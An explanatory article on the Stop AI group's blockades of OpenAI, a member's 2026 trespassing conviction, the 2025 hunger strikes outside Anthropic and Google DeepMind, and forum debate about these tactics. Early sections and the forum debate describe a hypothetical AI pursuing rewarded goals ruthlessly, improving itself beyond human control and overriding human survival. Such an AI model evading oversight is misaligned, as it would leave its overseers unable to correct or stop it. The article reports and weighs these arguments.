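# Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI and the hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

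## Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI and the trial that followed, 2024 to 2026

Stop AI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments worldwide to permanently ban the development of AI more capable than people. In September and October 2024, and again in February 2025, its members blocked a road and office doors at OpenAI and accepted arrest. A San Francisco jury convicted one member, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, in June 2026, and she went to jail that August. The group acted because it believed advanced AI could cause human extinction. Some prominent researchers share that belief, and the heads of the leading AI companies have endorsed a more guarded form of it.

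### The fear of extinction and the choice of tactics

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, a group that lobbies lawmakers about the danger, explained the fear in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, an August 2026 broadcast. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they grow a modern AI system by letting a neural network adjust billions of numbers to fit a mass of data, and nobody can yet explain what most of those numbers do. Developers then train the system with rewards for reaching goals, which in Leahy's view makes it ruthless about reaching them. Once such a system can do the work of the best AI engineers, it can build a better successor, which can build a better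 one again, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Because the result is software, it could run in millions of copies, each better than people at business, science and military strategy.

If the goals of those systems then conflicted with human survival, people would have no obvious way to stop them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is an AI told only to make as many paperclips as possible, which it does even if that means eliminating humanity. Each step of the argument is open to dispute, and the last is very hard to test in advance, so estimates of the danger vary widely. Stop AI's members like to cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED has put the chance that AI could "wipe us out" at 20%.

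In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they continued to build AI. OpenAI says it develops AGI so that the technology "benefits all of humanity". Stop AI believed the companies were themselves admitting the danger. One of its founders told a crowd outside OpenAI in February 2025 that the company was building something "that they admit could kill us all". Before her trial, Kaufmyn cited a remark by OpenAI's chief executive that the worst case is "lights out for all of us".

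Most people who worried that AI could cause extinction had chosen to work with the companies. In a profile of the protesters, Morgan (2026) writes that the AI safety community traditionally worked with labs, research centres and think tanks to influence safety procedures and government policy, and was cautious about street campaigning because it wanted to be taken seriously. PauseAI did campaign in the street, but its code of conduct requires volunteers to obey the law. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's *About Us* lists its aim as pausing frontier AI development until people can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control.

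Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI but wanted to go further than the group did, and they disagreed with it about breaking the law. Kirchner was a former electrical engineering technician who had moved from Seattle, and Reichstadter had a record of civil disobedience over climate change and abortion rights. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate US organisation, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The two men founded Stop AI in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* says it grew out of an informal "No AGI" hashtag. It began as a handful of people, several of whom shared a house in West Oakland. They modelled the group on Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, British environmental groups whose members block roads and buildings and expect arrest.

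### What Stop AI demanded

Unlike PauseAI's proposed pause, which could in principle end, Stop AI's proposed ban on AGI was permanent. Stop AI argued in its written proposal that no experiment can show that an AGI will never come to want something that leads to human extinction, so nobody should ever build one. No amount of safety research could meet this standard of proof, so the group has nothing to negotiate with a company about.

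Stop AI demanded that governments shut down all work on general-purpose models, destroy every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 system), disband the companies devoted to building such models, and track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons. It wanted a new US agency to police the ban, with members who all believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. It also wanted to outlaw all AI-generated images, video, audio and text.

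One of Stop AI's demands seems to have been written in haste. The proposal would first ban any neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly the figure for GPT-4, and then lower the limit to 10¹². Stop AI justified the lower limit by comparing it with the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But Watson's power is measured in operations per second, while the limit applies to the total number of operations used in training. A laptop can perform 10¹² operations in seconds. Taken literally, the rule would phase out almost every neural network in use, including the narrow tools that the group said it was willing to spare.

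### The blockade plan

Stop AI announced that its members would sit down in front of the gate of OpenAI's office at 575 Florida Street at noon on 21 October 2024. It claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI offices and data centres. The group made several arguments, which it did not always distinguish from one another.

Most directly, the blockades were meant to stop work by physically keeping employees out, and protesters could repeat this by returning after each release. The members expected to be arrested, intended to return to the gate eventually after their release, and planned to continue until a judge held them in custody. In this plan, staff were chiefly people to keep out. Stop AI addressed its case to the public and to governments, and its proposal includes no step in which engineers change their minds or resign after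 encountering a sit-in.

*OpenAI defected but we can take honest actions*, a forum essay making the case for outside pressure, argued that OpenAI was weaker than it looked because it was on course to lose $5 billion that year and needed new money from investors at least every ten months. According to the essay, concerned communities acting together could use protest and legal liability to frighten investors enough for OpenAI to fail, without having to halt the research themselves, and its failure would lower expectations across the industry.

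Stop AI also wanted the blockades to bring publicity. It cited research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth for the claim that movements which draw 3.5% of a population into active peaceful protest very often bring down a tyrannical government. The group expected blockades to spread the word until the United States reached that share, more than eleven million people, after which it would turn to China and Russia. As evidence that far fewer people might be enough, it pointed to Just Stop Oil, which it credited with ending new oil and gas licences in Britain. It did not try to separate the effect of Just Stop Oil's roadblocks from that of the change of government in 2024.

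Finally, the organisers planned for arrested members to plead the necessity defence in court, arguing that a minor offence was justified because it was needed to prevent a greater and imminent harm. They thought that if a jury accepted this defence, they might be free to keep blocking doors indefinitely. This overstated the effect of an acquittal, because one jury's verdict does not bind other courts or permit further offences.

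One organiser had a more modest aim, mainly to be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention while other communities worked to restrict AI's data, labour and hardware. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* objected that the group's claim of a more than 99% chance of extinction would put off even its natural allies.

### From the first blockade to the chained doors

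The October sit-in was not Stop AI's first action against OpenAI, although the group advertised it as a beginning. In a notice for its members' trial, Stop AI listed three actions in 2024 over which Kirchner and Reichstadter faced charges. On 12 September they blocked the road in front of OpenAI's building at 1515 Third Street. On 24 September and 21 October they blocked the entrance at Florida Street. The court had set the trial for 6 January 2025, and the group expected a postponement of a few weeks. No trial took place that winter, and the protests continued.

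Stop AI invited supporters to 1455 Third Street on Saturday 22 February 2025 for what it billed as a legal protest over the death of Suchir Balaji, who had publicly accused OpenAI of training its models on copyrighted work. The group said beforehand that at least six people would also risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, according to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Kirchner told the crowd through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the company's doors and invited anyone who objected to OpenAI's work to join in. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat, passed a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it. He, Kaufmyn and others then sat down in front of it.

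OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, which draws on testimony at the later trial, officers told the protesters they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused. The police cited them, and the chain was cut off the door soon afterwards.

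Fox LA and Transformer both give three arrests for that day. KQED, which had a reporter there, wrote that police detained several people, and it named Reichstadter and Kaufmyn. The District Attorney mentions citations but gives no number. These accounts are consistent if officers arrested three people and released them with citations, a common procedure for misdemeanours in California. The sources differ more about the chain. Levy's piece for the local station KALW, *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, reported that three members had chained themselves to OpenAI's doors to stop employees going to work, but in February 2025, at least, the chain was on the doors and the people were sitting in front of them.

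Few employees can have been trying to get in, because the offices were closed that Saturday. The four documented actions took place in under six months, all at offices rather than data centres, and the most dramatic came on a day when there was little work to interrupt. They fell far short of the repeated barricades in the plan and hardly tested the physical part of the theory. When Reichstadter later defended the blockades to KQED, he said that they had "gotten attention around the world" but did not claim that they had slowed OpenAI down.

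### The subpoena and Reichstadter's arrest

By late 2025 Reichstadter, Kirchner and Kaufmyn were awaiting trial together on charges of trespassing and related misdemeanours. They admitted obstructing OpenAI's business and said they wanted a trial to publicise their cause. Their defence therefore depended entirely on necessity, which is hard to prove under California's standard jury instruction. Defendants must show that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, created no greater danger than the one they were averting, had not substantially contributed to the emergency, and reasonably believed the act was necessary.

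Climate protesters had tried the same defense with mixed results, and the facts of this case made it harder to argue. The police had offered a lawful place to protest a few feet away, and it was hard to argue that a locked door at an empty office prevented anything. Kaufmyn spoke of a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years". That would be frighteningly soon, but courts usually have more immediate emergencies in mind.

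In November 2025, an investigator working for the defendants walked on stage at San Francisco's Sydney Goldstein Theater and served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena to testify. Altman was appearing there with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and the incident made national news. Stop AI said the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people considered the extinction threat from AI.

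Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. At a hearing on 21 November, Judge Maria E. Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge and issued a warrant for Kirchner, who had failed to appear and has been missing since. The trial was postponed to 5 December and then to 29 January 2026. A judge quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn hoped her lawyer would issue another, but neither the District Attorney nor the local press mentioned any testimony from Altman when reporting the outcome of her trial.

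A judge had ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI's premises after his earlier arrest. On 3 December he announced on X that he would continue to protest there, and the next day police arrested him outside the headquarters for allegedly breaching the order. Jail records showed him in custody without bond on 5 December. He was out of jail and still awaiting trial in February 2026, when Morgan published her profile, and he stood beside Kaufmyn on the steps of City Hall on the morning her trial opened. No verdict or dismissal in his case has been reported since then.

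### Kaufmyn's trial and jail term

Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about forty years, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city, and was tried alone. About twenty supporters came to the press conference beforehand. Gazetteer SF, which published *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, was the only news outlet to respond to the group's emailed press release. The judge had not yet ruled on whether to allow a necessity defence. Kaufmyn guessed that the trial would last ten days if he allowed it and less if he did not. She faced up to a year in jail but expected about thirty days.

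It is unclear whether the jury was allowed to acquit her on grounds of necessity. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, which suggests that the judge probably allowed some argument about the danger of AI. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, says the jury was not convinced that fear of AI justified breaking the law. This may mean that jurors considered the defence and rejected it, or it may just be the journalist's interpretation of the guilty verdict. The prosecutor, Michael Foley, thanked the jury for staying focused on "the facts of the case and the governing law", but his remark doesn't show whether they could consider necessity.

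On 9 June 2026, the District Attorney announced a guilty verdict on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. Kaufmyn said the verdict surprised her after Russell's testimony and left her "disappointed in humans". Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the count of interfering with a business on First Amendment grounds, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. If so, three convictions stand, although Democracy Now! still listed that offence in August.

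Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day served counts as two. He also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said she would challenge the stay-away order. There is no report of an appeal against the convictions. Kaufmyn said the group was already turning its attention from company executives to the legislators in City Hall, since "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

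She began her sentence on 14 August 2026. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) and Democracy Now! both described her as believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Reichstadter had been in the same county's jail eight months earlier, so the description is right only for a sentence after conviction. Her week in jail drew coverage from Britain and Israel, which the opening of the trial had not. Democracy Now! broadcast a statement she made from the jail, in which she warned that AI "may kill all of us" but spent longer on war, surveillance and lost jobs.

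## The hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind, September 2025

Guido Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes, according to Morgan, while he still faced charges over the blockades at OpenAI. On 1 September he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street in San Francisco, with a folding chair and a chalkboard. Within about a week two more men were fasting outside Google DeepMind in London. The hunger strikers appealed to employees entering the buildings, whereas the blockades had mainly tried to keep employees out.

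### Reichstadter's thirty days in San Francisco

Reichstadter, who was 45 and had run a jewellery business in Florida, had fasted in protest before. In April 2022 he went without food for about two weeks outside the office of the mayor of Miami-Dade County, demanding that she declare a climate emergency. At the end he felt he could have kept going, according to Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes outside the offices* (2025).

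His last meal before the new fast was chicken and pasta on the evening of 31 August, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to AI*. After that he took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. The date of that meal suggests the fast began on 1 September, but some reporters put the start a day later. SFGATE's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* gives Tuesday 9 September as the eighth day, which implies a start on the 2nd. The difference may be because Monday the 1st was Labor Day, a public holiday, so the protest's first working day was Tuesday.

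After a week, Reichstadter said he was "feeling good". Two days later, SFGATE's reporter found him hunched in a rollator, a wheeled walking frame with a seat, drinking water from a construction worker in Anthropic's building. *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike* reports that he was "holding up okay" when he spoke to Wilkins. By then, his body was burning fat for lack of food.

On the sixteenth day Reichstadter was well enough to record an interview of about an hour. He compared his protest to the 1963 civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, where police arrested thousands of schoolchildren. In his view those arrests changed how the country saw segregation and led directly to the Civil Rights Act. He seems to have hoped that visible sacrifice would move people whom argument had not. But the Birmingham children had an organised movement behind them, whereas Reichstadter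 usually protested with only a few supporters.

It was not entirely clear whom Reichstadter represented. Wilkins's early report, *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, described the fast as a Stop AI action, although by Morgan's account he had left the group the month before. In the interview on day sixteen, he still explained Stop AI's founding principle and recommended its website to viewers.

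He stopped after 30 days, around the end of September. His opening statement had not mentioned governments, but in his closing statement he accused "corrupt and inept governments" of protecting a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race".

### The two fasts in London

Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old from Saint-Cloud in France, had studied computer science and AI in Paris and worked on AI safety at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. He then moved into media, making a podcast, short videos and a documentary about American AI policy.

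Trazzi probably began his fast on Friday 5 September. Business Insider counted three days of protest by that weekend, and *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reposted his opening statement from X on the forum LessWrong on the 6th. Trazzi said he was there to support Reichstadter, and later wrote that he would probably not have gone to DeepMind without Reichstadter's example. Reichstadter told Wilkins that the two had not planned it together.

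Trazzi described the danger more cautiously than Reichstadter, who said in his statement that AI was already doing serious harm to society. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), a Business Insider essay based on a conversation with him on his fourth day, Trazzi said he did not believe current models could directly cause a catastrophe. He feared recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and thought AI would more likely than not reach that stage before 2030.

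Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam and joined him a day or two after the start. Sheremet said he would stay for "one to three weeks unless Google acts", so he was clearly not threatening to starve himself to death. Reichstadter said he would continue until Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed to meet him.

Trazzi told a critic online that he was watching his health, that medics at nearby King's Cross were ready to help, and that fasts of this length were relatively safe. A few days later he fainted. Two doctors advised him to stop, and on 11 September he announced on X that he had ended his hunger strike after about a week.

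Sheremet continued his fast. On Saturday 13 September, a reporter from The San Francisco Standard listened to a video call in which Reichstadter, nearly two weeks into his own fast, coached him on what to take. The day Sheremet stopped is uncertain, but the limit he had set himself would have run out in the last week of September.

### An immediate stop and a conditional pause

Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop developing frontier AI (the most capable general models) immediately, whatever its competitors did. He made this demand in a letter to Amodei and also asked him to do everything in his power to end the race between the companies. If Amodei was unwilling, Reichstadter asked him to meet and explain in person why he felt entitled to put society in danger (Zhou, 2025, *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*). Reichstadter also wanted the company to use its resources to promote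 an international agreement against the race. He did not object to all AI, and told Business Insider that "great things could be done with very limited systems".

Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, for a single public statement that the company would halt development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Sheremet repeated the request in almost identical words. Trazzi stressed that he was not asking one company to stop alone.

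A company would lose far less by granting the second demand than the first. Anthropic had just raised some $13 billion from investors to develop its models further. If it had stopped alone, it would have given up most of the business those investors were funding, and OpenAI, Google and others could have hired its engineers and taken its customers. The world might not have been much safer, because the other companies would have continued the race.

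If Hassabis had made the conditional promise, DeepMind could have continued as before unless every major rival agreed to stop. If they all had, DeepMind would have had to stop too and would have lost whatever its next models might have earned, but it would have kept its place relative to them. The promise itself would have caused only some awkwardness, since Hassabis would have been conceding in public that a halt might be desirable.

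Trazzi hoped that if one chief executive promised to stop if others did, the next would find it easier to promise the same. A chief executive who wants to slow down but fears falling behind has little reason to say so alone. That fear weakens once a competitor has made the promise, and a few such promises might give governments and companies a basis for further action. Trazzi told Business Insider that if enough chief executives made the promise in public, the result would be "global coordination around a pause".

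Trazzi had some reason to expect that Hassabis would listen. In February 2025 Hassabis had said that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it turns into a race, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). Trazzi argued that making the promise would simply be consistent with such remarks, and he denied portraying Hassabis as a villain. In the same February interview, however, Hassabis said that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them, which he said seemed very difficult to achieve. Hassabis could therefore have agreed with everything Trazzi said about the race and still thought that a promise between companies was the wrong way to address it.

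Trazzi also did not say which companies counted as major, whether they included Chinese developers, or how anyone would check that a competitor had stopped. A critic on LessWrong thought it extremely unlikely that all the companies would agree unless the US government told them to, and suggested asking Hassabis to call for government action instead. Another commenter, though sceptical of hunger strikes in general, thought the demand clever because its condition would never be met, so DeepMind could agree while giving up almost nothing and campaigners would still gain a public success. If so, the statement would have been useful mainly as a signal, and would not have restrained anyone unless other leaders followed.

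Trazzi was also inconsistent about what should stop. In his opening statement he asked for a halt to development, but in both Business Insider pieces he asked DeepMind not to release any more frontier models. A company that stops releasing models can still train better ones and use them internally. Trazzi mainly feared AI that automates AI research, which could happen entirely inside a company, so a halt to releases would leave much of the danger in place. His opening statement is therefore the better guide to what he wanted.

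Journalists often conflated the two demands. Business Insider wrote that both men were calling on companies to halt AI development, and The San Francisco Standard wrote that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies paused too, though Reichstadter had attached no such condition. The conditional version lasted longer as a slogan. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Sloan (2026) said one reason for joining a later protest was that its similar demand could conceivably be met.

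### What the hunger strikers asked of employees

Reichstadter addressed his opening statement to Anthropic's "management, directors and employees". He told them to stop their reckless actions immediately, work to repair the harm already done, do everything in their power to stop the race, and make sure society knew how much danger it was in.

These instructions are much clearer for a chief executive than for an engineer. Amodei could at least propose closing a research programme. An employee who wanted to "stop" might refuse certain work, argue with managers, speak to the press or leave, and Reichstadter did not say which he had in mind. None of the three men asked anyone to resign in his opening statement. The request to warn the public was the easiest for ordinary staff to act on. Reichstadter extended it to everyone who understood the risk, calling on them to "speak the truth with courage".

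Anthropic's leaders had spoken publicly about AI's dangers. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and in May 2025 he warned that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Reichstadter thought this fell well short of the company's duty. He also thought the warnings made its conduct harder to excuse, because Amodei acknowledged that the technology put Reichstadter's children at risk and the company kept building it.

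He believed individual engineers mattered a great deal. He told Zhou that nobody could predict when AGI would arrive, and that the decisive breakthrough might already be "sitting in the minds of one of these engineers". On the video call with Sheremet, he retold the biblical story in which Abraham persuades God to spare Sodom if it contains ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. Ten people probably could not have shut the company down, but they might have started an argument inside it or made one publicly.

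Reichstadter wrote a letter to Amodei and told Business Insider that he had delivered it to Amodei's desk. The San Francisco Standard reported that he handed it to the security guard in the lobby, which is more likely for a protester with no appointment. He said he delivered it on the first day of his protest, and Zhou gives the date as 2 September. It is not publicly known whether Amodei read it.

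In London, Trazzi and Sheremet also urged everyone at DeepMind, from directors to ordinary staff, to use whatever influence they had against the race, but they made their only specific request to Hassabis. They therefore asked less of staff than Reichstadter had. A DeepMind researcher who agreed with the strikers could urge Hassabis to make a statement without condemning the company or quitting, and could point out that the promise would bind DeepMind only if its competitors also stopped.

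Reichstadter still favored blockades. On day nine he complained to Wilkins that people were doing nothing while the companies endangered their lives, and he proposed locking the companies' doors. That proposal is in tension with an appeal to the consciences of the people inside.

### Why Trazzi thought Anthropic was a good target

Anthropic presents itself as the most safety-minded of the leading AI companies, and some people in the AI safety community wondered why anyone would protest there first. In a LessWrong comment about Reichstadter's fast, Trazzi said Anthropic might be the better choice, though he conceded that it was the more safety-conscious company and that protesting outside the most reckless ones made more sense at first glance.

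His main reason was that many Anthropic employees cared about safety, so a man on hunger strike at the entrance would cause more argument inside the company than at a competitor whose staff cared less. If security guards removed him, the argument would grow. Trazzi's example was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models. He believed the two main pressures on Anthropic over the bill had come from Amazon, one of its biggest investors, and its own safety-conscious employees.

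Trazzi did not work at Anthropic, and in the comment he offered no evidence for this account of events there. Even if he was right, the SB 1047 debate is only partly comparable to the hunger strike. Anthropic had to take some position on SB 1047, which was a pending bill, and employees could push for one that did the company relatively little harm. Reichstadter was asking the same people to support ending most of the company's work. Employees who join Anthropic because they worry about AI have usually also accepted its central argument, that it is better for a careful company to be at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones, so their concern about safety might lead them to listen to Reichstadter but not to agree with him.

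Trazzi also argued that Amodei would look inconsistent if he treated such a protester badly, because Amodei had recently claimed on a podcast to have done more than any other head of an AI company to speak publicly about the risks. Trazzi thought a meeting with the leadership was far more likely at Anthropic than at OpenAI, where security would probably have removed Reichstadter sooner because of Stop AI's earlier blockades. He also expected the protest to spread to other companies.

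The last prediction came true within days, though largely because Trazzi went to DeepMind himself. The meeting with Amodei did not follow.

### Silence from the companies, sympathy from some staff

In the first week, neither Anthropic nor DeepMind immediately answered Business Insider's request for comment. The San Francisco Standard reported in mid-September that Anthropic had still not responded publicly, and Morgan wrote in February 2026 that neither company had responded to the protests. Hassabis did not make the promise that Trazzi and Sheremet had asked for, although in January 2026 he talked publicly about slowing down.

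Neither company explained its silence. Anthropic's is in one way more surprising, because Reichstadter's fallback request was so small. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he told Wilkins. Amodei could have met him for half an hour without conceding anything about the company's plans. But a meeting would also have shown other protesters that a hunger strike gets results, and Anthropic might have kept quiet to avoid encouraging copycats or seeming responsible for a stranger's health.

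Some employees were friendlier, at least in London. During the fast, Trazzi wrote that employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony had expressed support in the street. He also reported on X that he had talked with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and with David Silver, a well-known researcher who had led the company's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The forum commenter who relayed this described Silver as "vaguely sympathetic". In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (January 2026), Trazzi announced a 22-minute documentary about the protest and said it had "received internal support from employees at DeepMind".

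All of these reports originate with Trazzi, who had good reason to want them to be true. His announcement did not say how many employees had supported him or what they had done. The conversations may well have happened much as he described, but it is easy to say something kind to a man on hunger strike, and some DeepMind researchers already thought the danger from AI was very high before the strike. The sceptic who had criticised the demand on LessWrong doubted that the fast had changed these researchers' minds, though he could imagine it prompting them to raise the subject with colleagues.

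There is even less evidence from San Francisco. Reichstadter said in his interview on day sixteen that he had talked to hundreds or thousands of people on the street, and that many immediately told him AI was going to kill everyone. These were members of the public, so their agreement is weak evidence about Anthropic's engineers. If his fast caused the internal argument that Trazzi had predicted, it did not become public.

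## How AI safety figures judged the blockades and the fasts

AI safety researchers and campaigners argued about the blockades and hunger strikes mainly on the web forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use money and time where they do the most good, and its donors fund much of the work on AI risk. Most commenters took the danger from AI seriously and asked whether these protests would reduce it, and hardly anyone defended the AI companies.

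### The argument over the blockade plan

Remmelt Ellen, a Stop AI organiser, posted the blockade plan on the EA Forum a week before the sit-in of 21 October 2024, under the title *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. Readers voted the post down to minus 13. They gave 121 points to a reply by a user called titotal, who said the group's press release would hurt its cause. The release put the chance that AGI would cause human extinction at over 99%, in bold and red. titotal expected people who read it to look up what experts think, find that even among people worried about AI only a fringe believe such a figure, and dismiss the group. Another user doubted that the public checks such things, and thought climate groups had done well with extinction claims that the science does not particularly support.

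Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher who leads PauseAI in Britain, began his comment on LessWrong with "Respect for doing this." He asked Stop AI to drop the 99% claim. Otherwise, he said, even its natural supporters in PauseAI would have to explain that they broadly agreed with the group but did not think extinction was certain.

Ellen accepted that the release was badly written. The release said that experts put the risk at 14 to 30%, a range he had already called dubious in his post. When commenters checked the surveys, he admitted that the range combined the mean from one survey with the median from a smaller one. One commenter said the median in the first survey was only 5%.

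Ellen did defend the 99% as a long-run estimate. He argued that complex machines sometimes fail in ways their designers did not foresee, that an AGI that maintained itself and ran much of the economy would keep failing, and that no control system could track all the effects of its actions. He also argued that, through a kind of natural selection, the parts and programs best at securing what machines need would persist and spread, and that machines can work well in temperatures and chemicals that kill people.

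The risk does add up this way if it never falls. A constant 1% chance of extinction each year comes to more than 99% after about 460 years. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. The figure depends on whether an advanced AI, or the people overseeing it, could keep driving the risk down. One commenter suggested dividing control among many independent systems that could restrain any one that went wrong.

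Thomas Kwa, another AI safety researcher, objected to the arguments as well as the writing. He said the arguments Ellen relied on, largely from the philosopher Forrest Landry, had the classic signs of crank science, and he cited a similar judgement by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher. Kwa also pointed out that semiconductor factories have failures all the time without these building up until everyone inside is dead, because people and automated systems notice and correct errors. Ellen replied that a factory needs living workers and a human economy around it, which limits how harmful it can become, and that a self-sustaining AGI would not have that limit. His reply gives a reason to worry about such a system, but it does not show that the system couldn't correct its own errors. Kwa also thought evolutionary arguments had misled respected scientists too often to justify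 99% confidence.

The figure was not much use in court either. The necessity defence requires an emergency, and Ellen thought that AGI within a year "makes no sense". He based the defence instead on harms he said OpenAI was already causing. Elsewhere in the thread, he listed lost jobs, deepfakes and training on copyrighted work. One commenter, MaxRa, thought the blockade might be too soon, and that the press would cover it more favourably after AI had done concrete harm.

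Jason, a commenter who had clerked in an appeals court, raised several legal doubts. He thought the police might release the protesters each time without bringing them to trial. Even if a court acquitted them, the police or OpenAI could still remove them, and the company could sue for damages. He also thought a small group could hardly block a headquarters or a data centre without trespassing. Ellen replied that the protesters were so far being released without trial, but he expected charges if the blockades continued. He had not considered a lawsuit, and wondered if it might be a chance to present evidence against OpenAI in public. On trespass, he believed the gate on Florida Street adjoined the public pavement. Kaufmyn's trespassing conviction, however, concerned a different OpenAI building.

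One LessWrong reader noticed that Ellen had written far more in his post about why AGI would be fatal than about how blocking a gate would prevent it. Ellen replied that he and Kirchner were too busy to write out their reasoning, and pointed to the Birmingham children's march and Just Stop Oil. Another commenter cited Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, who argues that people who say they support a cause but dislike its methods have still said they support it. According to Hallam, disruption also attracts the few people willing to take risks, and forces the authorities either to ignore a growing group or to overreact.

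In another forum post, *Alistair's Shortform*, Alistair took a similar theory from Martin Luther King Jr., who wanted protest to create tension that a community had to confront. The same discussion raised the danger that a blockade would turn OpenAI's engineers against AI safety, and related it to the "unilateralist's curse". When many people are each free to act alone, whoever is most optimistic about an action will take it, even if most of the others rightly think it harmful. Hallam has no answer to the danger of alienating engineers, because he treats the opinions of people unlikely to join the movement as unimportant, which a campaign that hopes to persuade engineers cannot do.

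### Samin's case against the fasts and Trazzi's answers

In September 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate who thought large protest movements could be very effective, wrote a long criticism of the hunger strikes while they were under way. He respected the strikers' courage but wished they had not started. He thought a hunger strike can work when it has a just demand, a wise strategy and a group of supporters, and when the target must either give in or look like a villain. He did not think AI companies would give in to a handful of outsiders, and he thought the public would not blame the companies for refusing, because people did not yet see the demand as legitimate.

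Samin wanted the public to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why, but he did not think a fast could convey this. People who already believe that a prison mistreats its inmates understand at once why one of them has stopped eating, whereas a passer-by who sees a man fasting against AI learns that he is frightened, but not why. Samin expected the fast to push the scientists' view further to the margins, if the American press covered it at all.

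Samin also objected to martyrdom. He said he would give his own life for some small chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, but he thought most people who believe they face that choice have miscalculated. He argued that the community should therefore discourage them, especially when others who share their values disagree about the likely results. He had talked to Reichstadter before the San Francisco fast and concluded that Reichstadter was doing it because it felt like the right thing to do, which Samin called "vibe-protesting". One commenter thought the calculation was trivial, since even a slight reduction in the risk of human extinction outweighs a single life. Another replied that many people in history have died uselessly for a cause, and that a firm rule against martyrdom protects suicidal people from inventing a justification.

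Trazzi replied from outside DeepMind that he thought most of the criticism applied to Reichstadter, and Samin agreed. Trazzi said Hassabis could reasonably grant his demand for a conditional pause. On publicity, he said Business Insider had already run two pieces and he had given three interviews in the past day. He denied acting out of powerlessness or on impulse. He said he had thought a lot about why the fast would do good and offered to explain in person, but he put little of his reasoning in writing.

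Samin still doubted that a promise from DeepMind would achieve much without government action. He also thought a hunger strike portrays its target as a villain, whatever the striker intends. Another commenter asked whether any protest avoids implying that its target has done wrong. Samin answered that most protests condemn a particular decision, whereas a hunger strike implies that its target is letting someone suffer or die.

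Samin said he would partly change his mind if coverage went viral in the United States with a good message. Trazzi had proposed that they look back at the end of the year, and in January 2026 he offered his documentary as the follow-up, listing coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News. This was substantial publicity for a two-man protest, but it fell short of Samin's test, and the message was mixed. The Telegraph's headline called the strikers "anti-AI doom prophets", according to ArnoldIT's *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025), a blog post that quotes the article. The article also reported that Hassabis and Altman had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which is close to what Samin wanted people to hear, but it quoted Reichstadter's claim that the AI leaders were "trying to kill you and your family" as well.

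### The empty threat

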